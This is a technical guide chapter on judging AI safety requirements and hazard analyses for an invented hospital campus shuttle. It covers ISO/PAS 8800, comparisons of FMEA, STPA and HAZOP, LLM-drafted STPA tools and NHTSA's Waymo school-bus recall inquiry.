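For road vehicles, the main guidance on this step is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800. It adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to components that use AI. It leaves hazard analysis to those standards, so a team already has its vehicle-level hazards and requirements when it starts using ISO/PAS 8800. The chapter on deriving requirements covers refining the description of the possible inputs, restricting wrong outputs, and designing metrics and thresholds. Other chapters cover architecture, data sets and measures during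 operation.

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of software that estimates a battery's charge, describes how this fits into the older process. The team allocates AI safety requirements to the AI system, then uses what it learns while trying to meet them to update the safety concept of the surrounding system. According to Patel and Jung, if an AI system meets its requirements in only part of its input space, ISO/PAS 8800 explicitly requires its developers to identify this and report it to those developing the larger system. If the shuttle's detector met its requirements everywhere except in low sun, its developers would have to tell the people who can change the route or the speed.

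The document gives no general error limits. ISO explains that the range of applications is too wide and the technology changes too quickly for detailed requirements on the process or the product, so each project has to build its own argument. This is reasonable, but it means the team must set the most difficult numbers itself. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds the existing measures in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for large language models in vehicles, for example on response delay.

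For now, vehicle teams still have to work with the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 and the 2024 edition of ISO/PAS 8800, but ISO is revising both. It marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026 and abandoned an earlier plan to split it into two preliminary specifications. On 7 October 2026, it registered two projects for full international standards: *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements. The second edition of ISO 21448 reached the working-draft stage in July, according to ISO. DIN, the German standards institute, also lists two technical reports begun in June, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, which may fill some of the gaps. Outside road traffic, ISO's committee draft *Earth moving machinery — Safety of the intended functionality*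 would extend the approach to machines such as excavators.

### AMLAS and the missing methods

The University of York has published two-part safety guidance that does not depend on the type of machine. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) describes how the parts fit together. The first, Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE), covers the whole system in eight stages, from the operating context to verification. In the fourth stage, engineers divide the safety requirements among the components and justify that each level preserves the intent of the one above. For each learning component, they then follow the six stages of the second part, Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), to refine the component's requirements (including those on data), develop the model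 and collect evidence for a safety case.

For the shuttle, SACE would lead to the requirement "report any pedestrian in the path by 11.5 m". Using AMLAS, the team would turn this into performance limits, a requirement that those limits hold across the lighting and weather in the ODD, and requirements on the training images.

Hawkins helped to write both guides, which makes the survey's criticism of them more credible. Shahbeigi and Hawkins conclude that neither explains in detail how to write a clear requirement for a learning component, how to judge whether it is good enough, or how to show that it follows from the requirement above. Their review of other research found partial answers at best:

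- Robustness has no agreed formal definition. Researchers usually study one aspect, such as image noise, without the wider operating context.
- Measures such as recall, the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds, do not translate directly into safety.
- Many researchers want data to be "complete" or "sufficient", but Shahbeigi and Hawkins found only one proposal for a benchmark against which to judge this.
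- There are few concrete methods for tracing a requirement from the system to the model, and retraining can break the links that exist.

Even the labels that define a correct answer can shift. In one cited experiment, people who labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, gave the same label only 81% of the time. If the shuttle's labellers were as inconsistent about half-hidden pedestrians, nobody could measure an error rate of 1.25 in 1,000.

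For traceability, Shahbeigi and Hawkins suggest *satisfaction arguments*, which explain why meeting a lower-level requirement is enough to meet the higher-level one. An argument for the shuttle's low-sun limit could read: "The hospital allows 2.5 missed or late detections per million hours in low sun. Pedestrians enter the path in low sun 0.002 times an hour. The shuttle stops within 11.5 m on a dry, level road. The limit is therefore 1.25 misses per 1,000 encounters." If the hospital later moves its visiting hours to sunset and the number of encounters doubles, a reader can see that the limit must fall to 0.625 misses per 1,000 encounters. A database link between the two requirements would not show that anything had changed.

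## Judging whether the analysis is good enough

The invented campus shuttle now has worksheets, a fault tree, a risk budget and a set of requirements. Before anyone builds on them, a reviewer has to decide whether the analysis is good enough. There is no complete list of hazards to compare the team's list against, so the reviewer has to rely on indirect evidence, starting with how well the chosen method has worked elsewhere.

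### Comparisons of the methods

In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) applied both methods to a forward collision avoidance system, which warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver does not respond. One researcher had already done the STPA for an earlier paper. A second did the FMEA from the same documents without reviewing the STPA results. The team roughly estimated that the two analyses took about the same time, and concluded that the methods deliver similar results.

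The two methods were similar mainly in the kinds of hazard they found. For example, FMEA found about as many software hazards as STPA, although STPA's developers claim it is better at finding them. The individual hazards overlapped much less. Of the 30 in the paper's detailed table, 11 are in both lists, 11 only in the STPA list and 8 only in the FMEA list. (A diagram in the paper gives 13, 9 and 8, but the percentages in the text match the table.) A team that used only one of the methods would have missed roughly a third of the hazards.

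The FMEA list includes a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking and an attacker who imitates a sensor, both of which are missing from the STPA list. The entry closest to misreading the scene is wrong input from the object detection system, which appears only in the STPA list. Its recorded causes are corrupted or delayed communication and malfunctioning sensors, but not a working camera that misinterprets the scene. Because each method had only one analyst, it is impossible to tell whether the differences come from the methods or the analysts.

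*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) used more analysts, with 21 students divided into three groups. After two hours of training per technique, each group applied STPA, FMEA and fault trees, each to a different system. The three systems were a train door controller, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

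| Technique | Share of all safety requirements reported | Share of requirement types covered | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first measure "recall", which usually means the share of everything there is to find that a technique actually finds. Here the three shares add up to 100%, so they show only the relative length of each technique's lists. STPA produced 36% more requirements than FMEA but took 23% longer, so the two produced nearly the same number per hour. Fault trees unsurprisingly did poorly, because a fault tree traces the causes of an unwanted event that somebody has already named. The students had little experience of safety analysis, and none of the three systems has to recognise people.

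Two other comparisons judge the methods by different standards. *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun, Li and Zio, 2022) applies the four methods to automatic emergency braking. The functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) examines how ordinary variations in a system's functions can reinforce each other. The paper evaluates the methods with a framework from research on why people accept new technology, and also discusses combining them. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* (Zikrullah, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compares STPA with functional hazard analysis, which examines what happens when each function of a system fails. It concludes that STPA is the better choice for systems made up of several interacting, software-intensive parts.

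None of the four studies measured which method had found the hazards that later occurred, so they do not show whether a longer list contains more real dangers or more trivia. To find out, two teams would have to analyse the same new vehicle with different methods and, without revising their lists, compare them with the hazards that occurred over several years of service.

The nearest thing to such evidence comes from outside the car industry. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot study at Google, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. According to the published account, doing this analysis at the start "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is encouraging, but the judgement was made in hindsight, and nobody tried another method on the same service.

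### Choosing by effort

If no method clearly finds more hazards, it makes sense to consider how much effort each takes. In *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, part of the University of York's guidance for automated driving, Hawkins reports that HAZOP and STPA are the two most commonly used techniques. ISO 26262 suggests brainstorming, checklists, FMEA and field studies, but Hawkins writes that none of these has proved particularly effective for automated driving, mainly because there are so many situations to consider.

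The German car industry has also become more critical of its traditional methods. VDA's *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), a guide to choosing among fifteen methods, describes existing risk analysis in practice as often too time-consuming and not effective enough. It still regards FMEA as suitable for software, and recommends combining methods. Its comments on effort and limits are useful for planning:

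| Method | Effort | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| HARA | Low | Looks for hazards from malfunctions |
| Structured "what if" workshop | Low to medium | Less systematic; depends on the team's experience |
| STPA | Medium to high | Documentation takes much longer than with older methods; no ranking of risks |
| FMEA | High | Covers only known states and functions |
| HAZOP | High | Weak on interactions between components |
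| Analysis under ISO 21448 | High | No ranking of risks; depends on the assumed operating conditions |

An architecture sketch like the shuttle's should be enough for a first pass at a HAZOP of the software, because the guide accepts a functional architecture as the starting point. Elsewhere the guide recommends a detailed software design, but requiring one would rule the method out at the concept phase.

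Hawkins cites a 2018 NHTSA analysis of automated lane centring. Its HAZOP applied 7 guide words to 24 functions, and 113 of the 168 combinations led to a hazardous malfunction. Its STPA identified more than 1,000 causal factors. Spending five minutes on each would take 14 hours for the combinations and more than 80 for the causal factors.

That comparison makes STPA look worse than it is, because a malfunction is not the same as a cause. The HAZOP team would still have to find the causes of its 113 malfunctions, and each could have several. The HAZOP's seven guide words also omit "late", so it may have missed some dangerous behaviour. Hawkins considers this HAZOP more a study of component malfunctions than of vehicle behaviour.

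A sensible plan for the shuttle might start with a short "what if" workshop with porters and dispatchers. The team could then apply HAZOP to the list of pedestrians and STPA to the planner's and dispatcher's decisions, and keep FMEA for the hardware and the labelling of training pictures. A reviewer should worry if the team used only one method because its software tool supported no others.

### How far analysts disagree

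Two teams may find the same hazard but rate it very differently. Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*. Their test vehicle, much like the campus shuttle, was a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h and no steering wheel or pedals. All twelve participants had experience of functional safety, and eight had taken part in international committee discussions on ISO 26262.

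Three groups of four rated the same two hazardous events in four 25-minute rounds. Some participants changed groups after the first and third rounds. Before the third round, the researchers gave everyone rules for rating severity and controllability.

| Round | Rules | Pod runs into a pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes without reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B and C | QM, A and B |
| 2 | No | QM, C and C | QM, A and A |
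| 3 | Yes | Three different levels, up to two steps apart | Three different levels, up to two steps apart |
| 4 | Yes | One or two steps apart | A, A and A |

In the second round, one group thought ordinary quality management was enough for the hazard of a pod running into people, while the other two chose the second-strictest level. The same design could therefore need very different amounts of work depending on which group assessed it.

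The rules helped less than Khastgir and colleagues had hoped. The groups fully agreed on only one event, in the last round, and two of the three groups had already rated it A without the rules. Controllability ratings varied more once the groups had the rules. The researchers provided no rules for exposure because they expected everyone to choose the highest class, but exposure ratings for the collision event varied more than severity or controllability ratings. The groups made different assumptions about the pod and its surroundings, and participants also mentioned differences in training and national background.

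Even if all three groups had agreed, their ratings could still have been wrong. In one part of the controllability table, a slow pod with strong brakes gets a worse rating when a collision is more than two seconds away than when it is only one or two seconds away, which makes no sense. The participants had instructions not to question the rules, so all three groups could have agreed on that rating.

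The severity rules would also produce an odd result for the invented shuttle. Suppose it is travelling at 25 km/h and a person is 8 m ahead. If the person is walking towards the shuttle at 5 km/h, the rules give severity 3 and controllability 3, which leads to ASIL D with the highest exposure class. If the person is standing still, severity falls to 2 and the result is ASIL C. Because the rules ignore frailty, an elderly patient who has stopped to rest gets less protection than a healthy visitor walking towards the shuttle.

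Khastgir and colleagues mention having a second team repeat the whole assessment, but consider it impractical for car makers because of the time and people it needs. A smaller version seems practical. The groups rated two events in 25 minutes, so a second group could rate the shuttle's ten worst events in about two hours. The two groups should write down their assumptions before they compare results, since differing assumptions probably cause most of the disagreement.

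A reviewer should also look closely at ratings that fall just below the next level. Khastgir and colleagues point out that developing a system to a higher ASIL costs more, which gives companies a reason to prefer lower ratings.

### Analyses drafted by language models

Language models can fill in worksheets much faster than people can. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) present a free tool that uses language models for several STPA tasks. They report high accuracy on real STPA models built by engineers and researchers. Such a tool could help even a team that wants to do the thinking itself, because keeping hundreds of links between hazards, control actions and constraints up to date is tedious.

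A complete set of links can give a false sense of quality, though. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), a language-model tool using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 performs an STPA of itself and identifies 13 losses, 15 hazards and 156 unsafe control actions. Every unsafe action is linked to a hazard, a constraint, a way of verifying the constraint and a controller responsible for it. The paper acknowledges that the links are complete because the program creates a slot for every combination and derives a constraint from every slot that applies.

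The model marked none of the 156 slots as inapplicable, while the human analyst in the collision avoidance study marked 43 of 84. The systems are different, so the comparison is loose, but some combinations of action and timing usually make no sense, and an analyst who never rejects one leaves that work to the reviewer. Of the 156 constraints, 38 cite no verified reference. The tool omits the reference when it has none, which is much better than inventing one.

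*Who Analyses the Analyser?* also compares models from five vendors on three hardware systems and finds that the models' thoroughness differed by more than a factor of three. A reviewer therefore needs to know which model a team used and what instructions the team gave it. Running a second vendor's model would be a cheap check, although both models may miss the same hazards if they were trained on similar text.

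For a particular project, the useful figures are the share of the experts' hazards that the model also finds and the share of its other entries that are trivial or wrong. The shuttle team could measure both by making its own list first. Suppose the team lists 40 hazards and the model produces 120 entries, 28 of which match the team's. The model has found 70% of the team's hazards. Checking the other 92 entries at five minutes each would take almost eight hours. If that adds 10 useful hazards to the list, the time could well be worth it for a vehicle that carries patients.

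People who start from a fluently written list of 120 entries may stop looking for what is missing, so the porters should walk the loop before they see the model's output.

### Stopped school buses as a check from the field

Recalls and investigations document hazards that really occurred, which the comparisons of methods do not. A current American case is NHTSA's investigation of Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Alphabet. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the investigation began in October 2025, after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus with its stop arm out and its lights flashing.

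Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished updating the software on all affected vehicles on 17 November 2025, and filed a formal recall in December. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the recall covered 3,067 vehicles. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after it.

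The Austin schools recorded 19 violations and the Atlanta schools six, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026. Its recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. NHTSA's new inquiry is not a finding against the company.

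The remedy was new software, which suggests that the cars had behaved as built. NHTSA calls the problem a defect, but a recall can concern a design decision as well as a coding error, so the problem could be either a fault or a functional insufficiency in ISO's terms.

Concept-phase analysis could almost certainly have found the hazard. School buses are a normal part of American traffic, and drivers generally have to stop for them when the red lights flash. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) describes cars that could pass a bus "after initially slowing or stopping". This behaviour fits a standard STPA prompt. An analyst who asked when releasing the brakes too soon would be unsafe could have written "the car moves off while the bus's lights are still flashing". The invented shuttle makes the same kind of mistake when a visitor crouches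 and disappears from its list of pedestrians.

Finding the triggering conditions would have been harder. The stop arm might be hidden behind another vehicle, or the software might treat a bus that has stood still for a while as an obstacle to go around. An analyst could guess at such causes before the software existed, but could not know which mattered. If several did, correcting one would have left the others in place, which may be one reason incidents continued.

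It is also possible that the update helped. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cars passed stopped buses 20 times in 100,000 encounters before the update and 30 times in 500,000 encounters after it. Most incidents would then have happened after the update, even though the rate fell from 20 to 6 per 100,000. NHTSA has not published its total count, and nobody outside can work out the rate without the number of encounters. A concept-phase team can avoid this problem by deciding early what the vehicle must record. For the shuttle, this means counting the times it stops for someone as well as the times it moves off too soon.

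The Tempe crash followed a similar pattern, since Uber knew about jaywalkers but had not designed for them. But two cases cannot show how often hazard analysis succeeds. Hazards that a team removes at the concept phase usually leave no public record, unlike those that reach the road and lead to a recall.

### Questions for a finished analysis

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote a set of safety-argument templates for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory that provide a useful structure for a review. They divide the claim that a hazard analysis is adequate into claims about the risk criteria, the process, the people, the scenarios, the causes and the possible controls. They also list "defeaters", which are reasons why these claims might not hold. For example, the likelihood of errors by a learning component may be hard to quantify, and they suggest assuming the worst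 case if necessary.

A reviewer of the shuttle's analysis could ask the following questions, which combine some of these defeaters with problems from the case studies:

| Question | Sign of a poor analysis |
|---|---|
| Who took part? | Only software engineers attended; nobody who works on the campus did |
| Which hazards can occur when nothing has failed? | Every cause is a broken part or a bug |
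| In what circumstances does each misreading occur? | The same vague cause, such as "camera error", fills the whole column |
| Which correct outputs could still lead to harm? | The team considered only wrong outputs |
| What assumptions support each rating? | The worksheet contains numbers but no reasons |
| What did the team leave out, and why? | Nobody kept the rows that a filter removed |
| How will anyone know that a measure works? | The measure is "improve training", with no limit on errors |
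| What new hazards do the measures create? | The team added a sensor but did not repeat the analysis |

A team can easily write plausible answers to questions like these, so the reviewer should also test the analysis. One way is to choose an incident the team did not use, such as a car that moves off beside a stopped school bus, and ask the team to point to the row that covers the equivalent situation on the campus. If the team has to argue at length to find the row, the engineers who design the brakes will not find it.

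Two independent lists also allow a rough estimate of how many hazards both have missed, which is more useful than an unsupported claim that the list is complete. In the collision avoidance study, STPA found 11 of the 19 hazards on the FMEA list, or 58%. If it found the same share of all the hazards, its 22 entries would imply a total of about 38. The two lists together contain 30, so neither analyst found the other eight or so. The estimate is too low if obvious hazards tend to appear on both lists, and too high if each method is good at finding what the other misses. It also leaves out anything that neither analyst could have imagined.

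#### Analyses from a supplier

The hospital may buy the shuttle's detector from a company that has already analysed it. VDA recommends checking first that the supplied analysis describes the system's boundaries, applies the agreed method correctly and contains no contradictions. The customer should then compare the supplier's assumptions with the real conditions of use. In VDA's example, a sensor works reliably up to 85°C, but the car maker installs it where the temperature can reach 100°C, which creates a new risk for the car maker even if the supplier's analysis is correct.

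For the shuttle, the equivalent would be a detector that the supplier analysed for city streets. That analysis might cover cyclists and umbrellas very well but omit hospital beds. The team should list every such difference as a new entry, even if the supplier's worksheet shows no open risks.

### When to reopen the analysis

An analysis can be good enough on the day the reviewer signs it and out of date a month later. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend reviewing it before the system moves to a new environment. VDA also advises companies to use problems in the field as input for new analyses. The team should agree on the events that reopen the analysis while it still remembers which assumptions matter:

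| Event | What to look at again |
|---|---|
| The route, the service hours or the permitted weather changes | Operating conditions, triggering conditions and how often each occurs |
| Something changes beside the route, such as a new nursery or building site | People nearby, hiding places, glare and reflections |
| Engineers move or replace a sensor | Sensor limits, interference and the timing of detection |
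| The planner's rules change | Unsafe control actions, especially when the shuttle moves off |
| An accident, a near miss or an unexplained stop occurs | The row that should have covered it, and similar rows |
| A count in service exceeds the assumed figure | The risk budget and the error limits that follow from it |
| A regulator investigates a similar vehicle | Whether the same behaviour is possible on the campus |
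| The supplier retrains the detector | Error limits for every condition, and all measures that depend on them |

Retraining is the easiest of these to overlook because the camera, the route and the written requirements stay the same. A supplier may also present it as a pure improvement. Suppose the retrained detector misses 3 people per 1,000 in its tests instead of 5, and wheelchair users make up 2% of the people in the test pictures. The old detector missed 10 of every 1,000 wheelchair users and about 4.9 of every 1,000 other people. The new one misses 50 and about 2. The overall miss rate has fallen by 40%, but the detector is now five times as likely to miss a wheelchair user.

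The team does not need to restart the analysis each time the detector changes, because the hazard "does not brake for a pedestrian in its path" and its severity are the same for any detector. But the team should repeat the tests for each condition and each kind of person, including those the old detector handled well, before the new version carries its first patient. It should also check the parts of the system tuned to the old detector's errors. For example, if the planner still waits for three matching detections, a new detector that flickers more could delay braking even if it misses fewer people overall.
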